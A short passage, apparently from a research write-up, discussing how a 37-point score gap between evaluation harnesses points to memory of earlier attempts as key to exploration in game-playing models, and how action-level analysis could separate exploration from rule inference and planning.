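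The 37-point gap between the harnesses suggests that keeping track of earlier attempts is a large part of exploring well. This fits the results for GPT-4 and for Singh and colleagues' food-only bird, which both explored badly without a suitable record of what they had tried. But a model also needs to infer rules and plan to win these games, and a single score doesn't separate those skills from exploring. To separate them, researchers would have to examine the model's actions, for example how often it repeats something it has already found useless.
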